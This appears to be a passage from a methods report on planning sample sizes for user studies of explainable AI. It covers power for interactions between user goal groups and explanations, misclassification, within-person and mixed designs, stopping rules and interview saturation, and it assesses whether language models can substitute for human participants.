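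*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, gives an even larger multiple by comparing the interaction with the average effect across both groups. In the same data, the interaction has twice the standard error, and Gelman considers it reasonable to expect an interaction half as large as the average effect. The interaction is then a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so distinguishing it from zero takes 4² = 16 times the sample. The formulas above give about the same multiple, since an average effect of 0.5 needs 126 people and an interaction of 0.25 needs about 2,010.

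*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, takes a dissenting view, pointing out that calculating an interaction involves the same amount of adding, subtracting and averaging as calculating a main effect. The disagreement is largely about scale. If researchers halve D, as this calculation does, its standard error is no larger than that of the average effect. But halving also turns a difference in benefit of 0.5 into an interaction of 0.25, so the bank still needs the same number of people.

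Many researchers enter f = 0.25 in power software because it is the conventional medium effect. For an interaction between two groups and two explanations, f = 0.25 corresponds to D = 1, as when an explanation improves one group's results by half a standard deviation and worsens the other's by the same amount. The software then recommends about 128 people. To plan for D = 0.5, the bank would have to enter 0.125. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), on explanations of recommendations made to groups of friends, used 0.25 for an interaction and got a minimum of 257 people for nine combinations, or about 29 in each. A sample of that size could easily have missed smaller interactions.

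Studies that don't make this adjustment can have too little power to detect an interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 0.18 for interactions of typical size. At that power, more than four in five studies would miss a real interaction.

### When the best explanation changes

Interactions are easier to detect if an explanation helps one group and harms another. In the invented scenario study in which everyone played a loan officer, the counterfactual lowered success from 70% to 55% for those deciding whether to overrule the system, but raised it from 45% to 80% for those advising the customer. For outcomes that are either a success or a failure, the variance in each cell is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The four variances add up to 0.865, and the interaction is 0.50,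 so

n = 7.85 × 0.865 / 0.50² ≈ 27.2,

which rounds up to 28 people per cell, or 112 in total.

A fairly small sample would therefore be enough for the bank to show that the goal matters, but not that the counterfactual makes people worse at deciding whether to overrule. Detecting that 15-point drop with 80% power takes 160 people per explanation, and 28 would give about 22% power. If the bank intends to withhold the counterfactual from loan officers on the grounds that it harms their decisions, it should plan for 160 people per explanation.

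### One significant result and one that isn't

Researchers often skip the test of the interaction. When an explanation has a significant effect in one group but not the other, they conclude that the groups differ. Simonsohn lists this among the reasons so many undersized studies of interactions appear to succeed.

Suppose the bank tests an explanation on 63 people per condition in each group. Engineers gain 0.50 standard deviations (p = 0.005) and applicants gain 0.30 (p = 0.09). Only the engineers' gain is significant, but the two gains differ by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.25. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 43% of the time even if the explanation helped both groups equally.

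A significant gain in one group but not the other is also common when the true gain is the same in both. If each test has 80% power, the probability that exactly one is significant is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. At 50% power, it is 50%.

In the police study, Mehrotra and colleagues tested their explanations on 12 retired Dutch police officers as well as the 180 lay participants. On a scale from −100 to 100, reported trust in the system averaged 61 among officers who saw text and pictures together and 41 among the other officers. The lay participants' trust didn't differ significantly between explanations. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign that user groups may respond differently, but they report no test of the difference between the groups.

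Such a test would have been unlikely to detect a difference. If the 12 officers were divided equally, three saw the combined explanation and nine didn't. By the textbook's formula, the test would have had 80% power only if the combined explanation's effect on trust differed between officers and lay people by at least about 1.9 standard deviations. Recruiting a million lay participants would have lowered that threshold only to about 1.87, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of officers. The officers were also at least 65 years old, while three quarters of the lay participants were under 35, so even a clear difference could have been due more to age than to police experience.

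### Rare groups

The smallest cell is hard to fill when few people have a particular goal. Suppose one in ten rejected applicants mainly wants to contest the decision. To compare two explanations within this group at the corrected error rate, the bank needs 84 people per explanation, or 168 in total. It would have to screen 1,680 applicants to find them.

Screening people to recruit equal groups may still be practical, since it takes only one question. Giving everyone the full study and sorting them afterwards wastes effort on the common group. To detect a difference in benefit of 0.5 between people who want to contest the decision and everyone else, the bank would need about 1,400 participants in their natural proportions, compared with 504 in equal groups.

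As a compromise, a study can keep everyone from the rare group and a sample from the common one. If the bank kept the 168 people it has already found in the rare group, it would need 249 per explanation from the other applicants. That makes 666 participants altogether, all of whom could come from the 1,680 it screened. But if the rare group has fewer than 63 people per explanation, no number of extra people from the common group can make up for it.

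These numbers apply when the bank already knows which goals to ask about. If it has to find the groups by cluster analysis, the sample requirements are different and depend on how far apart the groups are, as Dalmaijer explains.

### People in the wrong group

Some participants will tick the wrong goal, and some researchers will infer the wrong goal from a participant's job title. Both errors make the groups look more alike than they are.

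Let a share m of each of two equal groups belong in the other. If the true gains are A and B, the first group's average gain becomes (1 − m)A + mB, and the second's becomes (1 − m)B + mA. Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − 2m)(A − B). The required sample grows by 1/(1 − 2m)²:

| Share in the wrong group | Difference that remains, if the true one is 0.5 | Total sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 504 |
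| 5% | 0.45 | about 620 |
| 10% | 0.40 | about 790 |
| 15% | 0.35 | about 1,030 |
| 25% | 0.25 | about 2,010 |

So having 15% of participants in the wrong group roughly doubles the sample needed. Adding a second question to confirm each participant's goal, such as what they would ask the system first, costs much less than recruiting 500 more people. The calculation assumes that these grouping errors are random. If the people who misunderstand the list of goals also misunderstand the explanations, the comparison could be biased in either direction, and a larger sample won't remove that bias.

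### Giving each person both explanations

People differ in ability, and much of the random error in the calculations so far comes from these differences. If everyone works with both explanations, researchers can compare each person's two scores, and a good loan officer no longer gives an advantage to whichever explanation she happened to see. The number of people needed is

n = 2(1 − ρ)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

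where ρ (rho) is the correlation between a person's two scores. For d = 0.5, this gives 63 people in total if the scores are unrelated, 32 if ρ is 0.5, and 13 if it is 0.8. Small samples need about two more for a t-test.

*Bloom* (2025), a study of language models that help people change their behaviour, gives the sample needed to detect an effect size of 0.5 as 34 people for a comparison within individuals and 128 for one between two groups. These effect sizes are on the same scale only if the correlation between a person's two scores (ρ) is 0.5, because researchers divide the average change within individuals by the standard deviation of people's changes, but divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation of their scores. With 54 participants, the study could detect moderate improvements over time, but a difference between its two conditions needed an effect size of nearly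 0.8 to be detectable.

A comparison between goal groups can use a *mixed design*, because each person has one main goal but can work with both explanations. If ρ is 0.5, detecting a difference in benefit of 0.5 between two groups takes 63 people per group, or 126 in total, instead of the 504 needed if each person works with only one explanation. In the simulations in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a mixed design increased power by 75%, compared with 21% for committing in advance to a one-sided test.

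When each person sees both explanations, they may carry over what they learned from the first to the second. Researchers can deal with this by randomising the order and using different loan files each time, as long as the order has roughly the same effect on both explanations. This works well enough when the user's goal is to decide whether to follow a recommendation, but badly when the goal is to learn how the model behaves, because someone who has grasped the rules from the first explanation can't forget them before seeing the second.

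### Many files per person

Researchers usually ask each participant for several decisions, and it is a mistake to count every decision as a new participant. An officer who is careful with one file will probably be careful with the next. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If each person makes m decisions and every person sees only one explanation, the required number of decisions grows by

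1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) planned for 250 clinicians with four written cases each, and its power analysis covered ICCs from 0.1 to 0.4. The 1,000 decisions would be equivalent, by this formula, to about 770 independent decisions at an ICC of 0.1 and 455 at 0.4. Covering a range was sensible because the ICC isn't known until the data are collected.

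Detecting the rise from 66% to 76% in loan officers' correct decisions takes 320 officers per condition if each decides one application. With an ICC of 0.1, it takes 47 officers if each decides 20 applications and 35 if each decides 100. Adding more applications per officer cannot reduce the number below 32. Beyond a couple of dozen applications each, the bank gains more from adding another officer than from giving each officer more applications.

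The applications that participants judge are also a sample, so if 200 officers all judge the same five, the results may reflect something peculiar to those five. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared objective metrics with people's ratings of 25 or 30 explanations per data set, and reports 80% power only for correlations of 0.5 or more. More raters would make the overall rating of each explanation more precise, but detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same power would take about 85 explanations.

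A *mixed-effects model* handles both problems. This type of regression measures how much results vary between people and between files, and accounts for that variation when estimating an explanation's effect. The data from the Shapley value experiment, in which 37 people reviewed thousands of cases, require such a model.

Simple sample-size formulas don't exactly match an analysis that uses a mixed-effects model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested a conversational guide to explanations, calculated a sample size of 53 people per condition for an analysis of variance but then used a mixed-effects model. Simulation matches the planned analysis more closely. Researchers generate artificial results with the effect they hope to find, run the planned analysis on them, repeat this a thousand times or more, and count how often the effect is significant.

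### Losses and stopping rules

The calculated number includes only usable participants. *Explanation Navigator* recruited 320 people and lost only four to failed attention checks. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited 209 lay participants and kept 180. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) collected 265 responses and kept 196, after removing those that were incomplete or in English instead of German. At that rate, the bank would have to recruit about 680 people to end up with 504.

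Researchers should set exclusion rules in advance and, where possible, apply them before participants see an explanation. If a confusing explanation makes people give up, excluding those people afterwards will make the explanation look better than it is.

Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop recruiting. Suppose a team tests its results after every fifth of the planned sample and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the explanations are equally good, the team has a 14% chance of declaring a difference, almost three times the intended 5%. Continuing to recruit because p is 0.08 also raises this chance.

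Researchers can test the results before a study ends if they use a stricter significance threshold. With one test halfway through and one at the end, a threshold of 0.0294 for each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The bank's study would then need about 560 people instead of 504 if it ran to the end. If the true difference in benefit were 0.5, the study would stop at 280 people nearly half the time.

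Regrouping participants after seeing the results is as misleading as stopping data collection when the results look favourable. Simonsohn imagines a researcher who gets p = 0.14, splits the sample by the age of participants' fathers, and gets p = 0.048. With six possible goals and several ways to merge them, the bank could easily do the same, so it should publish its groups and its main comparison beforehand.

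### How many interviews are enough

Interviews serve other purposes, such as finding out which goals users have before writing a list of them, so a power analysis doesn't apply. Researchers usually justify the number of participants by *saturation*, the point at which further participants bring no new ideas. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies that Peters and Carman reviewed gave this or any other reason for its sample size.

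A short calculation shows what a given number of interviews can be expected to find. If a share p of a group has a certain goal and mentions it when asked, the chance that at least one of n people will bring it up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of hearing about a goal, the bank needs 11 interviews if a quarter of the group has it, 29 if a tenth does, and 59 if a twentieth does. It needs that many interviews in each role, because 30 interviews with loan officers may not reveal anything that applicants want.

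Researchers can easily declare saturation too soon. Suppose they stop after three interviews in a row without a new idea. A goal that one in ten people have will be missing from three interviews 73% of the time, so its absence is only weak evidence that users don't have it. Researchers can make a stronger case by reporting how many new ideas came from each interview and acknowledging that they would probably have missed rarer ideas.

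### When there are only ten experts

For many systems, the people whose goals matter most are hard to recruit. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 studies in which medical professionals assessed explanations. Most had ten or fewer participants, who usually saw every condition. In 29 studies, the researchers ran no statistical test, and none had registered their plans in advance. In 16, they assessed an explanation without comparing it with anything.

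Showing everyone every condition was the right decision, but a study in which ten people each see two explanations has 80% power only for effects of about one standard deviation or more. When experts are scarce, the worst response is to divide them among many conditions. Delaney and colleagues criticise an image study by Akula and colleagues that divided 20 machine-learning experts among ten conditions. The favourable result for the new method therefore came from two people, who saw five test images each. If all 20 had compared the new method with its best rival, the study could have detected a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations.

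A bank with eight engineers should therefore choose one comparison, test every engineer under both conditions, and use many faults of different kinds. It can follow the analysis in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), an application-grounded study of a medical support system. The study reports effect sizes within individuals, with intervals calculated by resampling the participants 10,000 times. It examines conditions one by one only if the interaction is significant, and it uses a *sign-flip permutation test*, which doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve.

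In this test, researchers calculate how much better each engineer did with the explanation than without it. If the explanation made no difference, each of these differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. Researchers therefore reverse the signs in every possible combination and see how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Eight engineers give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If all eight did better with the explanation, only two combinations are as extreme, the real one and the one with every sign reversed, so p is 2/256, or 0.008. With five engineers, the lowest possible p is 2/32, or 0.06, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level even if all five did better.

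The bank can save its engineers for questions that only they can answer. Lay participants can show whether people are able to read the rule set, and trainees can reveal faults in the test, but only experienced engineers can show whether the rule set helps them find an error in the bank's own data. The bank should publish each engineer's result in that study alongside the average, so that another bank with eight engineers of its own can repeat the study and combine the results.

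## Language models in place of human participants

The bank would need about 504 people to show that an explanation helps one goal group half a standard deviation more than another. A language model can answer the same questions cheaply and within hours, so several teams have tested whether models could stand in for participants.

### Five human studies re-run with 14 models

Kenny and colleagues adapted one human study for each of their five purposes and gave the tasks to 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen. They compared each model's ranking of the explanations with the human ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

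| Purpose | Task for the models | Human result to match | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a model | Edit the training data of a diabetes model | Hybrid dashboard, then data-centric, then model-centric | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Learn | Predict outcomes of an invented rule | Counterfactual, then causal, then none | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Rely appropriately | Judge whether someone earns over $50,000 | Similar examples, then no AI advice, then attribution | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
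| Act on advice | Rate willingness to carry out 200 plans for getting a loan | People prefer smaller changes | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |
| Engage | Rate the chance of seeing a recommended film | Order of six explanations | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The first three correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because three explanations can be ordered in only six ways, and three of those orders give a correlation of 0.5 or 1. Exact matches are more informative. Guessing would be expected to match the human order exactly in one of every six attempts, or seven of 42, and the models did so in 18. That is real agreement, although the 42 attempts aren't independent tests because the models were trained on similar text.

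GPT-5 mini had the highest average across the five studies (0.88) and Gemma 3 27B the lowest (0.31). Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Claude 4.8 Opus, for example, averaged 0.61, slightly below GPT-4o mini at 0.63. Kenny and colleagues recommend starting with GPT models and the larger Qwen models, but many of the models' intervals overlap, including those of GPT-5 mini (0.66 to 0.90) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.40 to 0.82).

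Agreement was least certain for improving a model. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both scored −0.50, which means that neither ranked the hybrid dashboard first. Its first place was the one clear result among the health workers. The task was also a coarse test, because each model was scored on 116 patients and one patient changed its accuracy by almost a percentage point. In a sample of 420 attempts, only 40 beat the best accuracy so far, 19 of them by a single patient.

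In a second reliance task, Kenny and colleagues had models identify someone's profession from a short biography. They left this task out of their main results because the models were so accurate without explanations that explanations could barely improve their accuracy. The same problem could arise with any goal that a model can achieve without explanations.

No person rated the 200 loan plans, so this study checked the simulated participants against an objective metric rather than directly against people. The correlation shows only that the models, like the participants in the original study, were less willing to make larger changes. A correlation of 0.76 therefore isn't better than one of 0.50, and may be less human, since people's willingness was only moderately correlated with the size of the change.

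### When a simulated ranking matches the human one

A model can be wrong about every score and still rank explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues write the model's average for explanation ξ as the human average plus an error:

μ_M(ξ) = μ_H(ξ) + ε(ξ).

The model keeps the human order of two explanations if its errors on them differ by less than the human averages do:

|ε(ξ₁) − ε(ξ₂)| < |μ_H(ξ₁) − μ_H(ξ₂)|.

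They compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose a model overestimates how many correct decisions the bank's loan officers make:

| Explanation | Real officers | Model's error | Simulated officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | +12 | 78% |
| Rule set | 64% | +15 | 79% |
| Feature attribution | 76% | +15 | 91% |

The simulation's errors for the attribution and for no explanation differ by three points, much less than the real gap of ten, so the attribution still ranks higher. But the real gap between the rule set and no explanation is only two points, and the simulation reverses it. The bank would therefore adopt a rule set that makes its officers perform slightly worse.

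The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the model overestimated the attribution by 20 points and was right about no explanation, the errors would differ by more than the real gap, but the order would still be correct because the error favours the attribution, which does score higher.

Across 26 pairs of explanations, more models ranked the pair in the same order as human participants when the gap between the two explanations in the human results was larger (a correlation of 0.54). Fourteen of the pairs come from the film study, so this is weak evidence for other purposes. It is also hard to use a small human gap as a warning that a simulation may be wrong, because a researcher who knew the gap wouldn't need the simulation.

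Comparing goal groups is harder still, because an interaction combines four averages, each with its own error from the model. An error that affects an explanation equally in both groups cancels out, but one that affects a single combination of group and explanation doesn't. For example, a model playing a rejected applicant might accept a plan to repay 10,000 that a real applicant couldn't afford, which would exaggerate the counterfactual's benefit for applicants only. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which re-ran an experiment on judging news headlines, concludes that models can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not necessarily its size or how strongly it varies across groups.

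Simulated participants may also show differences that don't exist in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cui and colleagues used language models to replicate 156 psychology and management studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be no evidence of a real effect.

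### Four simulated roles

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate different kinds of user. Each prompt first told the model that it was a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The model then rated an explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. The explanations came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual generator. The main analysis covers 9,988 evaluations of text explanations.

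| Quality | Developer's rating minus end user's | Share of variation linked to role (ω²) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1.84 | 0.71 |
| Interpretability | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| Clarity | 1.21 | 0.60 |
| Actionability | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| Help in calibrating trust | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Enough information for the task | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The difference in simplicity is about three standard deviations. For a difference that large, the sample-size formula for comparing two groups gives two people per role. Differences between groups of real people are usually much smaller. For example, the gap that Ehsan and colleagues found between students of AI and online workers corresponds to roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

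The wording of the prompts probably accounts for part of the gap. The prompt describes an end user who has "no technical background" and wants "a clear, simple explanation", and the model must then rate how clear and simple the explanation is. The gap also looks large because the standard deviation doesn't include differences between people, as a single simulated developer rates thousands of explanations.

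The simulated end user generally gave the lowest ratings whichever method had produced the explanation. Even if this gap between roles is real, it wouldn't amount to an interaction between role and method, and all four roles could still prefer the same method.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of 48 online participants, who rated explanations for one prediction task, whether a telephone customer would leave. Across four text explanations and eight qualities, the average human and simulated ratings correlated at 0.69. But the researchers averaged the human ratings over all participants and the simulated ones over all roles, so the comparison can't show whether real developers and end users differ as the simulated ones do.

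Combining the eight qualities also makes the model look better than it is. It could reach a high correlation by rating clarity above transparency, as people do, even if it couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, the quality closest to the rejected applicant's goal. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, so Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

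The ratings also depend on the choice of model. GPT-5.4's ratings of simplicity, the quality with the largest difference between roles, had a correlation of 0.80 with those of Claude Opus 4.7 but only 0.09 with those of Mistral Small 4.

These results don't justify treating simulated roles as groups of users defined by their goals. The prompts combine a role, a level of knowledge and a goal, and the study collects ratings instead of testing whether anyone achieved the goal. A convincing check would give the same tasks to real people with each goal and compare the interactions.

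### Variation within a person and between people

People's answers to the same explanation vary for two reasons, which Kenny and colleagues separate as follows:

total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's averages.

Suppose loan officers rate an explanation and their ratings have a total variance of 2.0. If 0.5 comes from each officer answering differently on different days, the other 1.5 comes from lasting differences between officers, such as experience or goals. Asking a model the same question a thousand times is like asking one officer on a thousand days. Kenny and colleagues collected 77 sets of film ratings from each model and stress that these aren't 77 independent participants.

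Repeated sampling misses a large part of the variation in people's answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After the average answer to each question was subtracted, 61% of the remaining variance was stable and 39% was noise. Almost nine tenths of the stable variance came from how each person answered particular questions, rather than from a general tendency to answer high or low. A model given a detailed description of each person recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variance, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Goal groups depend on the same kind of variation, because they differ in which explanation helps them rather than in how well they do overall.

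One possible remedy is to have the model play many different people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested this with 14,000 descriptions, each based on a real respondent to the European Social Survey. The descriptions accounted for 19% of the variance in the real people's answers. Measured on the same human scale, they accounted for 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the same description repeatedly, its answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people who fit the same description.

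Simulated groups therefore differ too much from each other and vary too little within each group. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the difference between two simulated groups, measured in standard deviations, would be three to four times too large. A bank that planned its human study around a difference three times too large would recruit only a ninth of the people it needs.

A realistic spread of answers doesn't prove that a model has solved this problem. In one of the data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined, training a model on human answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the model matched individuals less well than before training.

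### More simulated answers, the same error

Suppose 40% of a bank's rejected applicants would carry out a plan, but 60% of the applicants simulated by a language model would. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70% with 100 simulated applicants, and from 59% to 61% with 10,000. The bank's estimate is still wrong by 20 points with the larger sample, which is about the typical error of a survey of six real applicants.

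Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with the same two percentages. They also estimate how many people a model is worth by checking how many simulated answers it can supply before the intervals calculated from them miss the known human results too often. On American opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On predicting whether pupils would answer a maths question correctly, which is closer to a test of an explanation, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better, but checking that would require human answers.

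Kenny and colleagues' intervals have the same limitation. GPT-4o's correlation on the reliance task is 0.50, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.50. The model gave a partly wrong order so consistently that collecting more answers wouldn't correct it. Kenny and colleagues suggest about 100 simulated answers per explanation as a starting point, because samples of that size reproduced 93% of the pairwise orderings in the model's own full results, not the human results.

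Simulated answers can add some precision if researchers also test people. Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration* over treating models and people as interchangeable. In this method, researchers measure the model's error on real participants and use it to correct a larger simulated sample. With unlimited simulated answers, the best correction multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions of them. Across the four data sets that Ahn and colleagues studied, r² ranged from 2% to 11%. At those values, the bank would still need between 450 and 495 of its 504 participants.

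### Choosing what to test on people

Simulation saves more when it reduces the number of explanations that people have to test. *ConSim* (2025), for example, uses models to compare many concept-based explanations. The results are an approximation that can justify a later human study. Kenny and colleagues propose simulating the comparison first, with several models and wordings, and then testing a shortlist on people. Hullman and colleagues say a simulated run can also reveal faults in the study design, such as instructions that are easy to misunderstand. Suchecki and Florès accept simulated respondents for trying out questionnaires.

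The bank could start with eight explanations for rejected applicants, have models propose a change based on each, and run the proposals through its scoring system. If a capable model can't find a successful plan, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. Success is weaker evidence that the explanation would help an applicant, because a model may manage arithmetic that the applicant can't, and it doesn't face the applicant's financial limits. The bank should therefore drop only explanations that do clearly worse across several models, and include one of the dropped explanations in the human study to check the screening.

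Kenny and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the original study material, and they treated the human rankings as fixed, although some of the differences underlying those rankings weren't significant. They don't expect simulations to replace user testing, and they worry that careless use could favour "explanations that perform well for models but poorly for affected people".
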